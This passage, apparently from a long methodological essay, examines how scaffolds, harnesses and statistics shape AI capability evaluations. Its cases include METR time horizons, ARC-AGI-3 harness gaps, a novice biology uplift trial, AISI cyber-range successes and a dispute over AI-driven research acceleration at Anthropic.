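For three of the models, METR also ran the new suite on both systems, so the software and the tasks form a two-by-two design of their own. For o3 the horizons were:

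| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old tasks | 94 min | 78 min |
| New tasks | 116 min | 119 min |

o3's horizon rises by 27% in total. If the software changes first, it lowers the horizon by 17% and the new tasks then raise it by 53%. If the tasks change first, they raise it by 23% and the software then adds 3%. Any single figure for the software's effect on o3 would mislead, because the direction of the effect depends on the task suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon stayed between 56 and 59 minutes in all four combinations of software and task suite. METR's conclusion that the software explains only a small share of its revision looks right overall, but each model still has to be checked separately.

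### Claude Code and Codex

Some readers doubt METR's results because it mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, the model also gets advice before each step and rates several possible actions. Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, so one might expect models to have longer time horizons with those tools.

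METR (2026) compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 when each model was run in two different scaffolds. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, close to the 50% expected if the two scaffolds worked equally well. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5% of samples. Neither difference is significant, because significance would require a share below 2.5% or above 97.5%.

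METR checked for some obvious sources of unfairness in the comparison. It corrected runs in which the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of spaces or line breaks. It also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the preliminary horizon barely changed. One possible reason for the result is that the companies built both tools for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

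These results rule out a very large advantage for the commercial tools on METR's tasks, but not a modest one. METR reports no interval for the ratio of the two horizons, and a non-significant difference on a noisy measure does not show that they are equivalent. METR also did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, though the note's author doubts that it would more than double the horizon.

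### Cases where elicitation mattered much more

ReAct and Triframe already give a model tools, a large budget and a record of its work. A change in elicitation can have a far larger effect when the first setup lacks something the model needs.

A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, scored by how efficiently the player acts compared with humans. In September 2026, the nonprofit behind it, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (another word for scaffolds). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

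Those best scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same effort, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 points at the highest level to more than 80 at the level called "low", where Astra scored 17.5% under the Standard harness and 98.0% under the Provider Adapter. Effort hardly changes the score under the Provider Adapter, which is always above 96%. Under the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort. That may be noise, since ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, but noise is very unlikely to explain the gaps between harnesses, which are large and consistent.

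Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. The model's gain is still large at 55 points, but the mismatched figures make it 92. The mistake is easy to make. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in one column without naming the harness.

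Astra's two scores come from the same model and tasks, but several things changed at once between the two scores for o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024. OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* recounts that Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, reported about 10% on 18 April 2025.

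Epoch, quoted by BusinessGhana, said the scores might differ because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, more computing during the test or a different subset of the problems. The model had changed too. Dataconomy (2025) cites the ARC Prize Foundation's statement that the public version was tuned for chat and product use and had smaller compute tiers than the version tested in December. Testing every combination of two model versions, two elicitation methods and two problem sets would require eight scores, and the headline results provide two.

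In December OpenAI had also published a lower score for o3, which matched Epoch's result. This match suggests that much of the gap came from extra computing or other elicitation, but it doesn't prove it, because the effects of a weaker model and an easier set of problems could have cancelled out. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI's results for a smaller model, o3-mini, were also higher than Epoch's, and Epoch said that it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. Epoch's 10% counts heavily against using 25% to describe the product that people could buy, though it does not refute the 25% as a record of what OpenAI's December setup achieved.

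In June 2024, security researchers at Google found that the choice of elicitation could hide almost all of the difference between two models. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) had introduced tests that included finding and exploiting software flaws, and the models it tested did badly. Its prompt asked for an immediate answer, with no room for reasoning and no tools. In response, the Google researchers, Glazunov and Brand (2024), tested models in Naptime, a scaffold that let the models reason, run code, observe the program and check their solutions automatically.

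Glazunov and Brand first repeated the original prompt as a bridging run. In one category of task, the average scores (out of 1) with 20 attempts were:

| | Original prompt | Naptime |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Under the original prompt, the two models looked equally weak, but in Naptime GPT-4 Turbo led by 0.79. Because the interaction is 0.78, there is no single sensible way to divide the improvement between the model and the scaffold. GPT-4 Turbo could use the tools, while GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not. Part of the interaction may also come from the prompt's wording. One extra sentence explaining what kind of solution to look for raised another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 0.26 to 0.72, and Glazunov and Brand expected a similar gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

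The same method can split the effect of elicitation into parts. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 with the original prompt and one attempt, 0.20 with the original prompt and 20 attempts, 0.71 with the Naptime scaffold and one attempt, and 1.00 with Naptime and 20 attempts. The scaffold accounts for 0.69 of the 0.98 gain if it is added first and 0.80 if it is added second. The extra attempts account for the remaining 0.29 or 0.18.

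A second category shows why the evaluator should also check the tasks. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 on it in Naptime and 0.42 with the original prompt, both with 20 attempts and an improved way of detecting success. Glazunov and Brand then found that some tasks had an unintended easy solution. Removing it lowered the scores to 0.55 and 0.32. The scaffold's advantage fell from 0.34 to 0.23, so about a third of the original advantage had depended on the flaw. Even with Naptime's higher scores, Glazunov and Brand thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could matter in security researchers' daily work.

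### When the old model is no longer available

Companies retire models, so the cell most likely to be missing is the old model under the new elicitation. If the evaluator has kept the old setup, they can still run the new model under it. In the earlier example, this gives the 38% and one way to split the headline gap, with 8 points for the model and 17 for the elicitation. It does not give the missing 45%, which is needed to determine whether the old model's upper limit of 35% was wrong.

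The simplest response is to state bounds. If the new elicitation would not have hurt the old model, and the new model is at least as good, the missing score lies between 30% and 55%. The first assumption is not always safe, because GPT-4o and o3 did worse after METR's move. A narrower range requires an assumption about the interaction. If the evaluator assumes it is between −5 and 5 points, the missing score lies between 42% and 52%, with a standard error of 4.8 points at each end. Such an assumption can fail badly when only one model can use the tools, as the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo show.

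For GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, the score with settings like those of the Provider Adapter is missing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the closest available result, a rise from 13.3% to 38.3%. But OpenAI ran the public games, while the leaderboard scores come from a semi-private set. ARC Prize considers public and semi-private scores on this benchmark to be in good agreement if they are within 15 points. With that as a rough margin, Sol's missing score would be between 23% and 53%, and Astra's lead with such settings would be between 47 and 77 points. Even the low end is a huge improvement, so the uncertainty about Sol's score doesn't change the conclusion that Astra is better.

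School testing has dealt with the same problem for decades. In 1986 the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils, found an apparent substantial drop in reading among 9- and 17-year-olds but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, 1988). A review panel blamed changes in the test's design and administration, according to Education Week's *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988). One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, disagreed, saying the declines were real.

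Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) re-examined the declines in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. Education Week (1990) reported their conclusion that the declines probably arose because the 1986 test put questions from 1984 in a different context. They found a slight decline at every age, followed by a return to the 1984 level in 1988. They still did not consider the results fully understood, and officials again decided not to report the 1986 figures. The report's advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The questions had stayed the same while the conditions around them changed, much as when an evaluator keeps the tasks and replaces the scaffold.

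A capability test is less useful if evaluators blame the scaffold for every unexpected score. Education Week (1988) quoted a similar complaint, that a test does little good if people look for other explanations whenever it shows something unexpected. Running the old setup alongside the new one lets others check whether the scaffold explains the score.

Repairing the link afterwards may be impossible. Florida's 2006 reading test for third-graders included questions from earlier years to connect the scales, but at different positions in the test. The state hired the Buros Institute to review the problem, and the institute found no suitable formula to adjust for the change of position. The state and its contractors had also failed to find another way to connect the years, and the institute strongly recommended against rescoring.

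When a link exists but is imperfect, testers can add its uncertainty to the comparison. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, calls this the link error. The standard error of a change between two years becomes

$$SE_{change}=\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2+SE_{link}^2}.$$

In its simplest form, the link error is $s/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of questions the tests share and $s$ is the standard deviation of the shifts in their measured difficulty. Suppose two tests share 30 questions whose difficulties shift with a standard deviation of 22 points on the test's scale. The link error is then 22/√30, or about 4 points. If a country's average rises from 500 to 508, and each average has a standard error of 2.5, the change has a P value of 0.02 without the link error and 0.13 with it. Testing more pupils would not reduce the link error, because it comes from the questions.

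For a change of elicitation, the link runs through shared models instead of shared questions. Suppose eight models from the retired model's generation are still available, and the evaluator runs them under both setups. Their scores rise by 14 points on average, so the estimate for the retired model under the new elicitation is 44%. But the eight gains have a standard deviation of 5.2 points. If the sampling error of each gain is 3.4 points, the real variation between models is $\sqrt{5.2^2-3.4^2}\approx 3.9$ points. The retired model's gain could differ from the average by about that much, and the average of eight gains has its own error. The link error is therefore

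$$SE_{link}=\sqrt{3.9^2+\frac{5.2^2}{8}}\approx 4.3 \text{ points}.$$

Combining this with the paired standard error of 3.4 points gives $\sqrt{3.4^2+4.3^2}\approx 5.5$. The new model's estimated lead under the new elicitation is 11 points, with an interval from about 0 to 22. Leaving out the link error would give an interval from 4 to 18 and make the lead look much more certain than it is. The retired model's estimate of 44% has an interval from about 33% to 55%. This casts doubt on the upper limit of 35% but doesn't overturn it, whereas actually running the old model would have settled the question.

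The formula treats the retired model as one more draw from the same group as the bridging models. But eight models from one company may be a poor guide to another company's model, and newer models to an older one. More attempts at each task would not fix this. Adding bridging models would reduce the error in the average gain, but it would reduce the uncertainty about the retired model's own gain only if the added models resembled it.

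METR's five comparisons of Vivaria and Inspect show how imprecise a link based on a few models can be. On a logarithmic scale, horizons were about 6% lower under Inspect on average, and the changes had a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 1.3. For a retired model with a horizon of 60 minutes under Vivaria, the predicted horizon under Inspect on the same tasks is 56 minutes. The 95% range for that prediction is about 25 to 127 minutes, using the larger multiplier that a sample of five requires.

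Bridging runs are easier to make before the model's provider withdraws it. METR ran o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on its new tasks, using the old software, while both models were still available. An evaluator who knows that a new scaffold is coming can also run the old model with it in advance, even if the scaffold is still rough.

### Should elicitation be fixed or tuned to each model?

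The best argument for holding elicitation fixed is that it keeps human engineering out of the comparison. ARC Prize wants to measure how a model deals with an unfamiliar task, and a person who builds a scaffold for that task does part of the work. In a test described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-made harness but 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the high score reflected knowledge of the familiar game.

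A fixed setup can also distinguish between models when tuning would push them all to the top of the scale. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 under the official conditions, and The Next Web reports that the model cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Clearing every level does not guarantee a score of 100%, because the score also depends on the number of actions. But two models that both clear every level are hard to rank, while Opus 5 and Astra differ by 32 points on the Standard harness.

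The best argument for tuning is that a fixed setup may suit one model much better than another. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long. OpenAI trains and deploys its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so the low score partly measured how well Sol performs without something its users normally have. The settings OpenAI turned on are also general features of its service, unlike a harness built for one game.

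ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the foundation's interface to OpenAI's models lacked features that its interface to Claude already had. If it did, the elicitation was nominally the same but differed in practice. An evaluator who claims to hold elicitation fixed should therefore specify which harness each model used and what information the model could see and keep.

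The right choice depends on the claim. To test whether a new model is better than an old one, the evaluator should give both the same tools, budget and access to their earlier work. To estimate an upper limit on what a model can do, the evaluator should tune the setup to that model, since somebody trying to misuse it would. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score with separate labels in its test results, which is better when an evaluator has the resources to do it.

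When each model is tuned separately, the effort may be unequal. A developer preparing a release may spend weeks on prompts for the new model and an afternoon rerunning the old one. In the two-by-two example, the 45% would then be too low and the new model's 10-point lead under the new elicitation too large. In the first column, the old setup probably suits the old model better, which can make the new model's 8-point lead too small. Together, these errors would produce a positive interaction even if both models were equally able to use tools. A third column, with each model under its own best setup after equal effort, would help reveal this.

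Equal effort means trying the same number of prompts on each model and using the same amount of computing and similar staff time for tuning. The final settings can differ. METR does a modest version of this. Its preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, and it used those scaffolds to estimate their horizons.

The evaluator should also tune on different tasks from those used for the final score. Suppose ten prompts work equally well and random variation in the answers gives each score a standard error of 2.5 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be almost 4 points above the true value. An equally capable old model tested with only one prompt would then seem to be almost 4 points behind. The Next Web reports that the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under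 different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation for changing scores: settings and grading are often still changing just before a launch. In both cases the remedy is to choose the settings on practice tasks, run the final test once on fresh ones, and publish how many settings were tried for each model.

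## Does a later success refute an earlier finding that a dangerous capability was absent?

A later success refutes the earlier finding if the evaluator claimed that the model could not do the task and that claim covers the later success. Evaluators often claim less, such as that a model failed in ten attempts or that a trial found no significant effect. Those statements stay true even if someone else later gets the model to succeed.

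### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

A non-significant result is compatible with no effect, but also with effects of many sizes. Small studies often miss moderate effects, so an evaluator can get a non-significant result just by taking very few measurements.

To show that an effect is too small to matter, the evaluator needs an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof the other way round. They first fix a margin $\Delta$, the smallest difference that would matter. Then they try to reject two hypotheses: that the true difference is $\Delta$ or more, and that it is $-\Delta$ or less. If the estimated difference is $d$ with standard error $SE$, both

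$$\frac{\Delta-d}{SE}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{d+\Delta}{SE}$$

must be larger than 1.645. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests. Each test uses the 5% level, and the evaluator doesn't have to adjust for running two, because a claim of equivalence requires passing both. Passing both amounts to finding that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

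Suppose a model scores 60% on 200 tasks and 61% on a rerun of the same tasks, with a paired standard error of 2.8 points. The evaluator decided beforehand that a difference of 5 points would matter. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −3.6 to 5.6 points. Because it extends past 5, the evaluator can't yet claim that the runs agree, even though the difference is far from significant. With 400 tasks and the same scores, the interval would shrink to between −2.3 and 4.3, and the evaluator could claim agreement. Fixing the margin in advance matters because someone who had already seen the 5.6 could choose a margin of 6.

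A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. A gain of 1 point with a standard error of 0.3 has a P value below 0.001, but it easily passes an equivalence test with a 5-point margin.

For a dangerous capability, usually only the upper margin matters, because it isn't a safety concern if AI help makes novices worse at producing a virus. The evaluator can then run just the test against $\Delta$ to support the claim that any increase is smaller than $\Delta$.

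### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 participants could use only the internet. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

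Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues give a one-sided P value of 0.759 for an increase, which means that if the models made no difference, about three in four such trials would have at least four of the nine successes in the AI group.

The trial had only nine successes. When planning it, Hong and colleagues had assumed completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the completion rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

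Whether the trial excludes an effect of the expected size depends on how one measures the effect. The standard error of the difference is about 3.8 percentage points. For the logarithm of the ratio it is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac14-\tfrac1{77}+\tfrac15-\tfrac1{76}}\approx 0.65.$$

The table gives one-sided P values from tests against each expected effect. They are rough because the normal approximation is poor with so few successes.

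| Expected effect | As a difference | As a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption, 18.8% to 40.4% | 21.6 points, P < 0.001 | 2.15 times, P ≈ 0.06 |
| Forecast, 12% to 27% | 15 points, P < 0.001 | 2.25 times, P ≈ 0.05 |

So the trial is strong evidence that AI did not enable another 15 or 20 in every 100 novices to finish. It is much weaker evidence that AI did not double the number who finish, because doubling a small percentage adds only a few percentage points. Someone worried about how many people could make a virus might reasonably care about a doubling. If AI made no difference, a trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling from a base rate of 6%.

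The other results suggest some benefit from AI. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that pools all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. (The interval for the main outcome has the same upper limit by coincidence.) For the core sequence, the model's estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

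These estimates make better use of the data than a count of nine finishers. However, the researchers chose the analysis after seeing low completion rates, and the model's typical task is hypothetical. Their summary that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" completion is fair if "substantially" means 15 points or more, but shortening it to "AI does not help novices in the laboratory" would be a mistake.

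The trial also does not show what newer models can do, or what the same models can do for more skilled users. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, a weakness later models might not share. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

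Suppose a later team repeats the trial with the same models and rules but with 300 people in each group. If 36 finish with AI and 18 without, the ratio is 2.0, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.4, so the effect is significant. But this ratio does not differ significantly from the earlier 0.79. The difference between their logarithms is 0.93, with a standard error of 0.71, which gives a P value of 0.19. Pooling the trials gives a ratio of about 1.7, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.9. The second trial would refute a conclusion of no effect drawn from the first, but it would not overturn the first trial's measurement.

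For the two results to conflict, the repeat would have to find a ratio of about 3.2 or more. A trial with 2026 models could find a ratio of 5 without contradicting Hong and colleagues, because it would measure the effect of different models. A study that measured a different outcome could also find a large effect without contradicting them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) result that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus with AI as with only the internet. AI could help a lot with writing a workable plan but little with carrying it out at the bench.

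### What ten failures can show

Evaluators often report that a model never succeeded. The usual standard error is then zero, as it is for a perfect score, so they need an exact limit instead. If the true chance of success on each attempt is $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

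$$p_{upper}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 25.9%. A model with that success rate would have a 5% chance of failing all ten, and someone who later made ten attempts of their own would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 25.9% |
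| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For more than about 30 attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. A two-sided 95% interval for ten failures has a higher upper limit, 31%, because it puts only 2.5% in the upper tail.

A Bayesian calculation instead gives the probability that the success rate is below a given value. If we assume at the start that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then after ten failures there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 24%, and a one in 12 chance that the next attempt succeeds. For a task far beyond any existing model, that assumption gives too much weight to high success rates, and a prior that favors lower rates would reduce both figures.

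All these limits apply only to the setup that the evaluator tested. If a broken tool made all 300 attempts fail, the resulting upper limit of 1% would apply only to the model with that broken tool. Such a limit may be a poor guide to other setups. In Google's Naptime experiment, GPT-4 Turbo went from near zero to a perfect score when its setup changed.

### One success on AISI's cyber range

AISI tests models in simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete it from start to finish, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same underlying model) succeeded in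 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Fisher's exact test suits small counts like these. It holds the total fixed at nine successes in 20 attempts and calculates how likely each split between the two checkpoints would be if both were equally good. There are 184,756 ways to pick which ten attempts belong to the first checkpoint. In 18.5% of them, that checkpoint gets three successes or fewer, and in another 18.5% it gets six or more. The P value is therefore about 0.37.

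The increase in the success rate from 30% to 60% could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −12 to 60 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of this size, AISI would have needed 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint. The two counts therefore don't prove that the newer checkpoint is better at this attack, though it may well be.

The first success in April had already refuted a different claim, that no AI system could complete The Last Ones. That claim implies a success rate of exactly zero, so one success is enough to refute it, even if no test of average performance is significant. Three successes in ten attempts therefore refute it as well as 60 in 200 do.

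A later success refutes the earlier finding only if the success is genuine. If the scoring software wrongly passes one failed attempt in 100, ten failed attempts have almost a 10% chance of producing at least one apparent success. An evaluator can tolerate a small error rate in an average over 500 tasks, but not when the conclusion depends on a single success. Somebody therefore has to read the transcript and check that the model did the steps itself, within the rules, without a leaked solution or human help.

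People also say "cannot" when they mean "almost never". If the claim is that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, one success in ten attempts would not refute it, because a model with a 1% success rate has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once. Three successes in ten would refute it, because that model's chance of at least three is about one in 9,000.

For a second range, Cooling Tower, the answer depends on which model the claim was about. The range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The newer Mythos checkpoint solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) notes that its predecessor could not complete it. If the predecessor also had ten attempts, Fisher's test gives a P value of 0.21, so AISI's data would not show that the newer checkpoint is better at this task either, and the older one might have succeeded with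 more attempts. The newer checkpoint's success refutes the claim that AI cannot solve Cooling Tower, and also the claim that "Claude Mythos Preview" cannot, if the name covers every checkpoint. It doesn't show that the older April checkpoint could have solved it.

None of this establishes how the models would do against a real company with people defending its network. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that its evidence does not cover defended enterprise systems.

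### AISI's revised doubling time

AISI has also revised its estimate of how fast the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

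Testing a revision like this takes some care, because a new trend line normally reuses most of the old data. If the second fit includes everything in the first, plus newer models, and a single steady trend fits them all, the variance of the change in slope is the old variance minus the new one. Suppose the growth rates were 1.5 and 2.55 doublings a year, as here, with standard errors of 0.6 and 0.4. (These standard errors are invented.) Treating the estimates as independent would give a P value of 0.14. Allowing for the shared data gives

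$$z=\frac{2.55-1.5}{\sqrt{0.6^2-0.4^2}}\approx 2.3,$$

and a P value of about 0.02. The newer models would then be poor candidates for the old trend, even though the two slopes seem compatible at first sight.

After February, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend, and that caution seems right. Two models released close together are not enough to tell a steeper slope from a one-off jump after which growth continues at the old rate. Results from models released over the following months could show which it was. But the two results do refute a forecast that no model would reach their level so soon, just as one completed attack refutes a claim that no attack can be completed.

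### Did METR contradict Anthropic about the speed of its research?

Sometimes the earlier finding is that a capability has not passed a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one way to meet it is for the pace of improvement to double, so that one year brings two years of progress at the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that the trend would bring even greater acceleration if it continued.

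In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The newsletter thezvi gives the card's estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5 times. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November, after its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

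The two accounts look contradictory, but they differ in what they measure and when:

| | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 card | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Quantity | Sustained acceleration attributable to AI | Total acceleration on well-specified tasks |
| Baseline | Progress without significant AI help | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Result | At least 1.5 times, no sustained doubling | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

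The gap could arise solely because the two estimates measure different quantities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. If the total pace is 2.0 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times. METR could then be right that the pace had doubled even if Anthropic was right that AI had not doubled it by itself. However, the policy threshold is easier to meet than the standard in the card's finding, because it requires AI to account for only a substantial part of the doubling.

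METR also had newer data. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, it estimates that benchmark scores are growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put the figure at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Three of those unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

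The choice of baseline matters about as much. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the correct baseline were 20% faster than METR's, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Other analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last result could mean either that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, which would exaggerate the growth since, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

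METR's report therefore doesn't contradict the Opus 5.5 card. An estimate of "at least 1.5" is even consistent with the 1.9. But the report makes the card a poor guide to Anthropic's pace in October, and someone who remembers only "no doubling" will misjudge that pace.

The disagreement over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is more direct, because METR examined much of the same evidence for the same period. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

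The public wording was literally accurate about that indicator, since a factor of 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers far more assurance than the evidence did, because no measurement in this field can separate 1.97 from 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations lean towards thinking the models had not.

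A finding of absence can also fail without any later success, if its evidence was too weak from the start. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk, partly because of the sample size and wording of a staff survey. Benzinga (2026) reported that by August, Anthropic had lowered its confidence that research was not yet twice as fast, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Once models solve nearly everything in a test, their scores can't rise much even if the models keep improving, so a flat score no longer indicates slow progress.

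Some larger numbers in this debate measure researchers' productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, argued from an eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Staff who used the company's best internal model estimated their own speedup at about 12 times on average, but METR treats those self-reports as very weak evidence. Anthropic's policy distinguishes researchers' productivity from the pace of progress, which also depends on computing power and experiments. A twelvefold speedup for individuals would therefore not refute a finding that progress had less than doubled.

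### Testing for a change and testing against a threshold

Whether the estimate has changed and whether it is above the threshold are separate questions that need separate tests. A test for change compares two estimates and has to account for random error in both. Because the threshold is a fixed number, a test against it only has to account for random error in one estimate.

On a logarithmic scale, METR's factor of 1.9 is 0.64, with a standard error of about 0.16. The whole interval is above 1, which is strong evidence that progress on the index has sped up. But the estimate doesn't show whether the factor is above or below 2. The one-sided P value is 0.63 for a claim that it is above 2 and 0.37 for a claim that it is below. For an estimate of 1.9 to show that the factor is below 2, the standard error would have to be about a fifth of its present size. An evaluator who can't get that much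 precision should say that the estimate is too close to 2 to tell.

The two kinds of test can easily lead to different conclusions. Suppose a developer sets a danger threshold at a 50% success rate. A model solves 47% of 1,000 tasks, which is significantly below the threshold (one-sided P = 0.03). A second evaluator draws 1,000 fresh tasks and gets 51%. The change of 4 points is not significant (P = 0.07), so by that test the second result doesn't overturn the first. But there is no longer significant evidence that the model is below the threshold.

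The reverse happens when a model goes from 20% to 35% on 400 tasks. The change is highly significant, but the model is still far below 50%. AISI's results on The Last Ones fit the first pattern. If the threshold were a 10% success rate, 3 successes in 10 attempts would not quite show that the model had passed it (one-sided P = 0.07). Six in 10 would leave almost no doubt, but the change from 3 to 6 is not significant.

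A Bayesian version gives the probability that the true value is above the threshold. If the evidence and any earlier beliefs combine into a roughly normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, that probability for a threshold $T$ is

$$\Pr(\text{value}>T)=1-\Phi\left(\frac{T-m}{s}\right),$$

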